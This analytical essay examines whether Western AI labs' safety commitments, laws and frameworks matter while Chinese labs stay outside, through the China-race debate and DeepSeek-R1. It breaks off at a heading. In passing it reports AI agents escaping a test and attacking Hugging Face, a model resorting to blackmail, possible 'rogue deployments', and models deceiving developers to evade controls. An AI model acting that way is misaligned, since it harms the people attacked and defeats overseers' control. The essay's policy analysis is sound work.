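# Whether Western AI Developers' Safety Commitments Matter When Chinese Labs Stay Outside

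## What Western developers have promised

A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, train the world's most capable AI models. The leading American developers, with their best-known products, are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Europe's main developer is the French company Mistral. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; the e-commerce group Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; Tencent, which owns WeChat; and three younger firms, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (now also called Z.ai). People who follow the industry call such companies frontier developers, or labs, because they work at or near the limit of what AI can do.

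In a series of public safety commitments since 2023, Western (American and European) labs have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, publish how they do both, and hold a model back in extreme cases. Most Chinese labs have not joined these commitments.

### Some basic concepts

The promises concern harm on a very large scale, part of which would come from misuse. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has compared the labs' published policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the most common worries as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

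The other part is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. Developers train a model on examples and rewards, and what it learns can differ from what they meant to teach. In the spring of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents already in use inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without humans knowing.

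Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission and train away its safeguards. Someone who steals the weights therefore gets the benefit of the money and computing power spent developing the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and the developer cannot take back. Chinese labs release many of their best models this way, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private.

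The idea of free-riding comes from economics. If one country cuts its carbon emissions, every country benefits from the cooler climate, including those that cut nothing. AI safety is similar wherever the harm would spread. A lab that spends three months making a model safer lowers the risk for everybody, and a competitor that spends no time on safety benefits from the lower risk and gains three months.

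### The Seoul Commitments

The most widely signed promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, date from May 21, 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 original signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and one Chinese company, Zhipu. Nvidia, the American startup Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20.

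*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) sets three outcomes in eight numbered paragraphs, five of which cover how companies will identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. A signatory agrees to assess a model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It also agrees to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give examples. It agrees to describe how it will keep risks below those thresholds, including how it will secure unreleased model weights, and what process it will follow if a model reaches one. In the strongest promise, a signatory commits, "in the extreme," "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

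The accountability outcome covers internal governance, including named roles, clear responsibilities and enough resources. The transparency outcome obliges companies to publish how they are carrying out the commitments, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework describes which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold.

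Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For models at that level, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, tighter access rules, continual attempts to break its own safeguards, and stronger security. Under the Seoul text, a company would have to stop if its safeguards did not bring the risk back below its own threshold.

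Much of this is loose. Each company sets its own thresholds, taking advice from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. Signatories may change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The text contains no penalty for breaking the commitments. It also defines frontier AI as only those models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so on a literal reading a developer who stays a few months behind the leaders has promised very little.

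By December 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories that had not produced one, including Mistral and the three Chinese signatories. Of the 12 frameworks, 11 cover the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. Those numbers are fairly high for a voluntary scheme, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded 12 frameworks, found the commitments often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every best practice from its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

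### Before and after Seoul

The Seoul commitments drew on earlier pledges. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models internally and externally before release and protect unreleased weights. That same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Its members, now including Meta, later agreed to share information with one another about flaws in their models, attempts to gain unauthorized access and newly dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine labs twice a year, the Forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but it did not disclose which firms had shared what.

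At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

Since then, legislators have turned some of the promises into legal duties. The European Union has gone furthest. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate society-wide risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models physically and digitally secure. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that under the code's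 safety chapter, a company must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before deploying it, and on that basis whether to continue development.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. No Chinese lab is on the list, but the AI Act still applies to companies that refuse the Code. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that the EU's powers cover any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

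Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, gain access to models, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response. The first fine, if one comes, will be better evidence of how strong these powers are than the requests for information.

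In the United States, the states have legislated first. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developers to evade their controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 according to The Paypers (November 2026), sets a 72-hour deadline. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

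California lets developers choose their own thresholds. A company now breaks the law if it ignores its framework, but it can legally loosen the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version.

### Four kinds of commitment

The term "safety commitments" is too broad for arguments about competition with China, because some of the promises it covers burden developers much more than others. These promises fall roughly into four kinds.

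| Kind | What a developer promises | Where the law now backs it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and thresholds | To look for dangerous abilities and decide in advance how much risk is too much | EU evaluation and risk duties; California's framework rule |
| Transparency | To publish frameworks and test results, and to report incidents | EU, California, New York and Illinois |
| Security | To protect weights and internal systems from thieves and insiders | EU duty to secure the most advanced models |
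| Pacing | To delay, slow or withhold a model when safeguards fall short | EU Code's check before a developer proceeds |

Transparency mostly takes staff time. Security costs a lot of money, and the strictest measures also slow research because people work more slowly behind internal barriers. For models able to automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt barriers and monitoring strict enough to bind even a company's own chief executive. Testing costs money and takes perhaps a few weeks before a release, though much of it runs in parallel with other work. The larger burden comes when testing finds a problem, because the developer then has to build safeguards or wait.

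Pacing, in the strict sense, means developing frontier capabilities below full speed without stopping, and the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy is its extreme case. How far keeping that promise sets a lab back depends on whether the lab withholds a model or stops developing it. A lab that withholds a model from the public loses sales, but it can still use the model internally to build the next one. Something like this happened in 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos, which the Future of Life Institute says found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. In June, the public got Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards. Stopping development sets a lab back much further because it delays every later model too.

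Pacing is also where Western promises have weakened most. Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some of the old unilateral commitments survive only as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not bind itself to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has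 not yet arisen.

Anthropic's remaining commitments are conditional. They apply to models that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it can match their standard. It doesn't promise to delay if a close rival has poor safeguards, which is the case that worries critics most, although it says it would strongly consider a pause outside these two cases.

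Like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases citing what competitors do, the Future of Life Institute found in its index. The slowdowns that several lab leaders endorsed in 2026 depend on Chinese participation. Standards also vary among Western developers. The same index gave failing grades to xAI and Mistral, both of which signed the Seoul commitments.

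Restraint can mean any step that limits what a developer trains, uses or releases, or how fast, for the sake of safety. Western labs may keep to some of these limits while most Chinese labs accept nothing comparable. Would the world then be safer because some leading developers are more careful, or would those developers fall behind until the least careful ones decide how much risk everyone bears?

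## The case that Western restraint only helps Chinese labs

President Trump, the Speaker of the House and many commentators expect careful developers to fall behind. The dispute intensified on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI models had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

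Amodei wants outside evaluators working inside every frontier lab, and Anthropic accepted this immediately, without waiting for others. He also wants labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a deal with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing would not mean halting training, and that the United States could take part in a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with him. Trump rejected the idea the next day.

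### The argument step by step

The journalist Derek Thompson often hears a short form of the argument, which he sets out in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026). America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. People who reason this way accept the danger and feel trapped. Critics of restraint go further and hold that slowing down is itself the dangerous choice. In full, their case runs like this:

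1. Restraint costs speed. A lab that tests for longer, withholds a model or trains more slowly reaches each new capability later than it could have.
2. Chinese labs will not match it.
3. The American lead therefore shrinks, or passes to China.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse for safety, because Chinese labs take fewer precautions, and worse for freedom, because an authoritarian government would have the strongest AI.
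5. So Western restraint makes the world less safe.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, one of the experts Thompson interviewed, gives the second step some support. He thinks Chinese firms are more serious than most people believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts across nearly all fields. In his account, they see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and then use the results, which is roughly what economists call free-riding.

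Much of the fourth step is common ground. In testimony to Congress, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) gave the example of a model resorting to blackmail and argued that the United States could manage such risks at home but not in China. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic holds that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules that govern AI. Some people go further, and AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes their view that American values will spread automatically if America wins, and Beijing's will if China wins, so nothing matters as much as moving faster.

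### What its holders said in 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the case bluntly on September 8, when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. At an event hosted by the right-wing news site Breitbart that day, he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that "nothing else would matter" if it pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he made a similar argument in June, when he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI.

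Trump responded to Amodei on September 13. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". The next day, he wrote in a post that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). He also called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to *Trump calls data center concerns a 'conspiracy'* (Altoona Mirror, 2026).

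House Speaker Mike Johnson made a narrower objection. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN on September 13 (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). Two days later he said that labs could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. He also supported independent auditors and transparency from developers, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

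Among commentators, Elliot Leavy made this case most fully, in the British opinion magazine UnHerd. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) names two ways to win: own the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or reach superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. He argues that China already leads in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads in six months for Alibaba's Qwen, and that this lead gives it leverage across the developing world.

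### Any restraint, or only slowing down?

These critics disagree about which kinds of restraint help China. In the weak version of the argument, only slowing down does, and labs may test their models, publish the results and guard their weights as much as they like. In the strong version, any restraint helps China, because every rule takes up staff or time, or limits labs' freedom to release models.

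Johnson holds the weak version, since he wants auditors. Bessent's position is close to Johnson's. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent refuses to let the government become a "liability shield" for the labs and holds OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Bessent is also open to some cooperation with Beijing. In early October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported on an American plan for the two governments to alert each other to AI emergencies. Trump's posts of September 14 come close to the strong version, and Leavy defends it outright, objecting to inspectors and pre-release tests as well as to delay.

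The strong version is much harder to defend. Publishing a safety framework is a small burden, and guarding model weights may well help America keep its lead. Leavy's best point is that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so America could not compete with Qwen at all if every developer had to be able to withdraw its models. Bessent shares part of this worry. Revell (2026) reported in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* that he told Congress the country needs more open-source models, and that Chinese firms train their own on the outputs of closed American ones. But a lab could still host Amodei's evaluators and test a model before releasing its weights, which would delay the release without ruling it out.

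The weak version also has an oddity. Bessent says the labs "can slow down any time they want to", and Johnson says much the same, but if slowing down hands the lead to China, it does so whether a company or Congress makes the decision. Perhaps the two men object mainly to legal compulsion. Another possible explanation is that a country's lead is the lead of its fastest lab. If Anthropic slows down alone while OpenAI and Google carry on, Anthropic may lose customers, but America stays about as far ahead as before. The lead is at stake when all the top American labs slow down together, by law or by the kind of agreement Amodei wants. So the argument is strongest against a joint slowdown and rather weak against one company's promises, as long as another American lab is close to the front.

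### How much danger on each side

Even if the first four steps are true, whether the fifth follows depends on the relative sizes of two effects. Suppose restraint lowers the chance that an American model causes a catastrophe by an amount *r*, but raises the chance that China takes the lead by *p*. Suppose also that a Chinese lead would add *h* to the chance of a catastrophe, or of something equally bad. Restraint then makes the world less safe only if *p* × *h* is larger than *r*.

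In an example with invented numbers, restraint cuts the first risk by 2 percentage points and makes a Chinese lead 5 points more likely. Restraint would then do net harm only if a Chinese lead raised the chance of catastrophe by more than 40 points.

Trump and Bessent each simplify this calculation. If an AI takeover is a hoax, as Trump says, then *r* is zero for that risk, and almost any downside to restraint outweighs the benefit. Bessent sets *h* near its maximum. Yet even if a Chinese lead meant certain catastrophe, restraint would still be worthwhile whenever *r* was larger than *p*, and neither of those depends on how terrible a Chinese lead would be.

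The third step also fails to distinguish a shorter American lead from a Chinese one. Restraint might cause only the first, while the fourth step concerns the second. A country that is nine months ahead and gives up three is still ahead. Critics can fairly reply that a shorter lead leaves less room for caution later, when models will be more dangerous, and less margin for a theft or a surprise. Amodei accepts this, and would have the democracies slow down by no more than the length of their lead. He and the critics therefore disagree about how much restraint America can safely exercise, which is a narrower dispute than it seemed in the September exchanges.

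### Lead in what, and for how long?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, criticizes the idea of a "lead". In *The Race to What?* (2026), he accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei's warning about China has what debaters call an "incomplete link chain". A country can lead in benchmark scores, cyberattack, cyberdefense, robotics, manufacturing or adoption, and different countries may lead in each. A lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. It would be serious if Chinese systems could break into American weapons and American systems could not detect or repair the damage, but not if China were merely one place ahead on a leaderboard, particularly if the order changed again a month later.

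The two governments may be pursuing different goals. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that frontier capability will bring an unassailable strategic advantage, and China as betting that adoption at scale and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more. Leavy distinguishes two ways to win along similar lines. If America slowed down at the frontier, it might lose the race to superintelligence without affecting its position in cheap open-weight models, where Leavy himself says it is already behind.

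The best reply to Bauschard is that frontier models are general, so a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at breaking into computers too. Anthropic's Mythos has found thousands of new vulnerabilities, which suggests that a few months of exclusive access to such a model might be very useful to a military. The reply is strong for cyberattacks but weaker for drones, Amodei's example of how China could dominate militarily, because, as Bauschard points out, someone has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units.

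The question of duration is harder to answer. A lead of a few months matters most if the leader can use it to do something the other side cannot later undo.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this possibility a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, meaning an advantage big enough for "complete world domination". An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes two ways to get one, though it presents both as doubtful. A superintelligent system might cripple an enemy's military command through cyberattack, or it might improve itself repeatedly (recursive self-improvement), perhaps within weeks, until no rival could catch up. The idea nevertheless shaped American policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how, after the release of ChatGPT, policy circles in Washington came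 to believe that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson he agrees that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. But he doubts that superintelligence would let China disable America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and hold it in permanent subservience, which is how he paraphrases Bessent's fear. He says nuclear security specialists find this very hard to believe. An attacker would have to neutralize every missile submarine at once and be sure of having done so, because a single survivor could destroy several cities.

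A defender of Bessent could answer that an attacker need not find the submarines if it can cut them off from their orders, but nuclear states have long planned for losing contact with their forces. It seems better to drop the word "decisive". A year's advantage in cyberattack might let Beijing coerce Taiwan or read most of what Western governments write. Those outcomes are worrying and far more plausible than world domination, but *h* is then much smaller than Bessent's language implies, so restraint would have to raise the chance of a Chinese lead by more before it did net harm.

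Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that the same systems will obey the Chinese state. This is not quite fair, because Amodei covers both cases in the passage Bauschard quotes. Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, they could still dominate democracies by force.

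The first of those cases weakens the strong version of the argument. A Chinese lead is worse for safety only if American labs are more careful than Chinese ones, and they are more careful largely because of their restraint. If American labs drop their precautions to stay ahead, they also give up much of the safety reason for wanting them ahead. The critics would be left with the argument from freedom, which is serious but does nothing to lower the risk of losing control of an American model.

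Bauschard also worries that racing could start the war it is meant to prevent. He cites a 2025 report from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Washington would be similarly tempted if China were about to pull far ahead. This risk is mainly a reason not to seek an overwhelming lead, and hardly applies to keeping a modest one.

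### Which premises need evidence

The first three steps depend on facts that analysis alone cannot settle: how much a given precaution slows development, how large the American lead is, and how easily Chinese labs can close it by copying or stealing. If Chinese labs advance partly by following American work, as Chorzempa's remarks suggest, an American slowdown would slow them too.

Bessent is certain that the Chinese would not pause. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, calls the belief that China would race on to victory "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Chinese labs' signed commitments, their actions, and their government's requirements are better evidence than either man's confidence.

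The safety half of the fourth step depends on the same record, because a lab can take precautions without joining a Western pledge. The freedom half is partly a value judgment about how much risk of losing control of AI to accept in order to keep the strongest models out of the Chinese Communist Party's hands. Evidence about the lead cannot settle that judgment, but it can show how often the choice arises. Many people in the West began to see a Chinese lead as a practical possibility in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model.

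## How DeepSeek-R1 changed the Western debate

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump began his second term. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, four months earlier, but it hid o1's reasoning from users and said little about how it had trained the model. DeepSeek showed users R1's reasoning, described the training in a paper and published the weights for anyone to download.

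The method was fairly simple in outline. DeepSeek started with V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December 2024, and set it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model made many attempts at each problem, and training strengthened whatever produced the correct ones. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples. R1-Zero still learned to write longer reasoning and correct its own mistakes, so any lab with a good general model could try the same method.

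In DeepSeek's paper, R1 scores 79.8 percent on a hard American high-school mathematics competition, and o1 scores 79.2. On graduate-level science questions, o1 leads by 75.7 percent to 71.5. R1 was far cheaper, at $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, against $60 for o1. But Singer (2025) notes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that OpenAI already had a significantly more powerful model, o3, from December. He adds that Moonshot, another Chinese company, had also produced a rival to o1, so DeepSeek was not an isolated case.

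### The $5.6 million figure

Much of the shock came from how little DeepSeek said it had spent. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) recounts that in December 2024 the company reported training a model on the level of GPT-4 for just $5.6 million. That model was V3, which R1 was built on. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million for the final training run. Bank of America called the figure misleading because it left out research, experiments, architectures, algorithms and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. It also left out the cost of buying the chips. In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 took another $294,000 of chip time.

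Amodei put the number in context in a February 5 interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology. He said that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $30 million one year costs $7.5 million the next. In his view, DeepSeek had made some real innovations, but its costs were following the same trend as everyone else's. He said it had about 50,000 chips, relying on estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had not confirmed. He thought the new development was that a Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies that could make models at or near the frontier.

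NBC DFW reported that DeepSeek's app had risen to the top of Apple's App Store and roiled American markets. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". On January 27, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost 17 percent of its value, or nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then. Trump told House Republicans that evening that DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call for our industries", although he also welcomed cheaper AI. He treated DeepSeek's success as a matter of competition and drew no lesson about safety.

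### One model, several conclusions

On January 29, Amodei published an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, about the American rules that keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. He argued that R1 made the rules "even more existentially important", though many people had concluded that they had failed. A few tens of thousands of chips had been enough to come close to the frontier, but he expected the next generations of models to need millions, and export controls could still keep China from getting that many.

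A week later, Amodei connected this to safety. Opponents of AI legislation had long said that if America slowed itself down, China would jump ahead. "That argument is absolutely correct," he told ChinaTalk. If the two countries were evenly matched, he argued, neither could risk slowing down to be careful, because each would have to worry about both the other's unsafe models and its power. He proposed widening America's lead. With a two-year lead, which he considered the largest possible, America might spend six months making its models safe and still be ahead.

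Amodei accepted most of the critics' premises more than a year before he called for pacing, but reached a different conclusion. He saw two ways for a country to stay ahead, going faster or holding its rival back, and only the first uses up the time available for safety. He also expected some acceleration to be necessary and admitted that the whole plan might be futile.

OpenAI put more emphasis on the competitive threat in its March 2025 submission to the White House, which was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan. DeepSeek, the company wrote, "shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing". OpenAI compared DeepSeek with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that Washington had long treated as a security threat. It used R1 to argue for fewer rules at home and strict ones against China. It offered to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for federal protection from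 the many AI bills in state legislatures, and it asked for a secure right to train on copyrighted material. It also wanted to keep China out of the group of countries with access to American AI technology.

The first half of that argument had a gap, because no American safety law limited what OpenAI could train or release when R1 matched o1. Safety law therefore can't have been the reason DeepSeek caught up. State laws might still have slowed OpenAI later, and dozens of conflicting ones would have been a real nuisance, but R1 was not evidence that they would slow it. OpenAI also had reasons to want relief from state rules and copyright suits regardless of what happened in China.

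Experts also disagreed about export controls on chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. RAND took the episode as a reason for smarter controls. R1 was weak evidence for either side, because the controls had serious gaps while DeepSeek was buying chips. According to Amodei, its stock probably included H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits and could sell until Washington closed the loophole in 2023. It probably also had some 10,000 of the better H100s, which must have been smuggled in or bought through other countries.

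Amodei also wanted to ban sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was still legal to sell there and good for running reasoning models. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licenses for those sales, but in July it said it would grant them.

### Paris and London

France hosted the next AI summit on February 10 and 11, three weeks after R1's release. Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul Commitments there. He thought R1 gave American and Chinese companies a reason to agree on safeguards, because powerful Chinese models without safeguards could threaten American security too. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the commitments that month, but DeepSeek, which had signed a similar Chinese pledge in December, did not.

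The governments instead shifted their emphasis away from safety. France had named the event the AI Action Summit, and Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He warned Europeans against excessive regulation and against cheap technology subsidized by authoritarian governments, such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The declaration was vague and nonbinding, so China gave up little by signing it, but the American and British refusals were at odds with the idea that China was the only country holding out.

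Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Many people in AI safety saw the new name as a retreat, but the institute kept testing frontier models and studying whether they could escape human control. In June, the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

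### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

The labs' safety frameworks are better evidence than speeches of how competition affects restraint, because companies use them to state what they will do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised on April 15, 2025, sets two danger thresholds. A model with "High" capability in biology, cyberattack or AI self-improvement could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. OpenAI promised not to deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards, and to stop developing a Critical one until it had determined what safeguards would be sufficient.

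The "Marginal risk" section contains an exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

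The reasoning is easiest to see with open-weight models. Suppose anyone can download a model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus, and remove its safeguards in an afternoon. A would-be terrorist whom ChatGPT refuses will then use that model, so the refusals protect few people but still frustrate biology students. Chinese labs release many of the strongest open-weight models, so one of them could well be the developer that triggers the clause.

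Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The last condition only requires OpenAI to be somewhat more careful than the rival, so if other labs adopt the same rule, they may all settle near the level of the least careful developer. OpenAI wrote that it included the condition to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition does limit how far standards can fall, but that limit depends on the least careful lab. Because two unsafe models reach more people than one, the condition about overall risk should constrain OpenAI more, provided OpenAI applies it strictly.

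R1 itself could hardly have triggered the clause. OpenAI had rated o1 only "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as Singer notes, and R1 was about as capable as o1. The framework also states that OpenAI's most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology. Amodei said much the same about DeepSeek's models in February, although they had performed poorly in Anthropic's safety tests.

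OpenAI next had to rethink its framework because of dangers from its own models, not because of a rival. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites two causes for concern, the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring would add about 20 percent to its computing overhead. OpenAI was willing to accept a substantial loss of speed to address these dangers.

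### Similar wording at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework two weeks after R1's release. Google wrote in the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". In an accompanying post, Google DeepMind (2025) described security as a collective-action problem, in which one company's precautions are worth much less if others don't take them. Securing one company's model does little to keep its capabilities from thieves if they can steal an equally capable model from another company.

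By September 2025, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* no longer contained the sentence saying that its adoption depended on others. It still said that some measures would work for society only if all relevant organizations offered similar protection. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, moved the comparison with rivals into decisions about individual models. When Google judges whether a model is safe enough to release, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. According to the framework, Google's release probably adds little risk if those models are equally capable and have few safeguards.

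This allowance applies to misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Google left the comparison with other companies' public models out of the equivalent list for models that could automate AI research, which the framework treats together with misalignment. That seems right, because a terrorist can switch to another company's model, but a rival's carelessness doesn't make Google's own model less likely to sabotage Google's research. For security, the comparison covers both kinds of model, so Google may accept the same level of protection that other companies give similar models.

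### Anthropic and pausing alone

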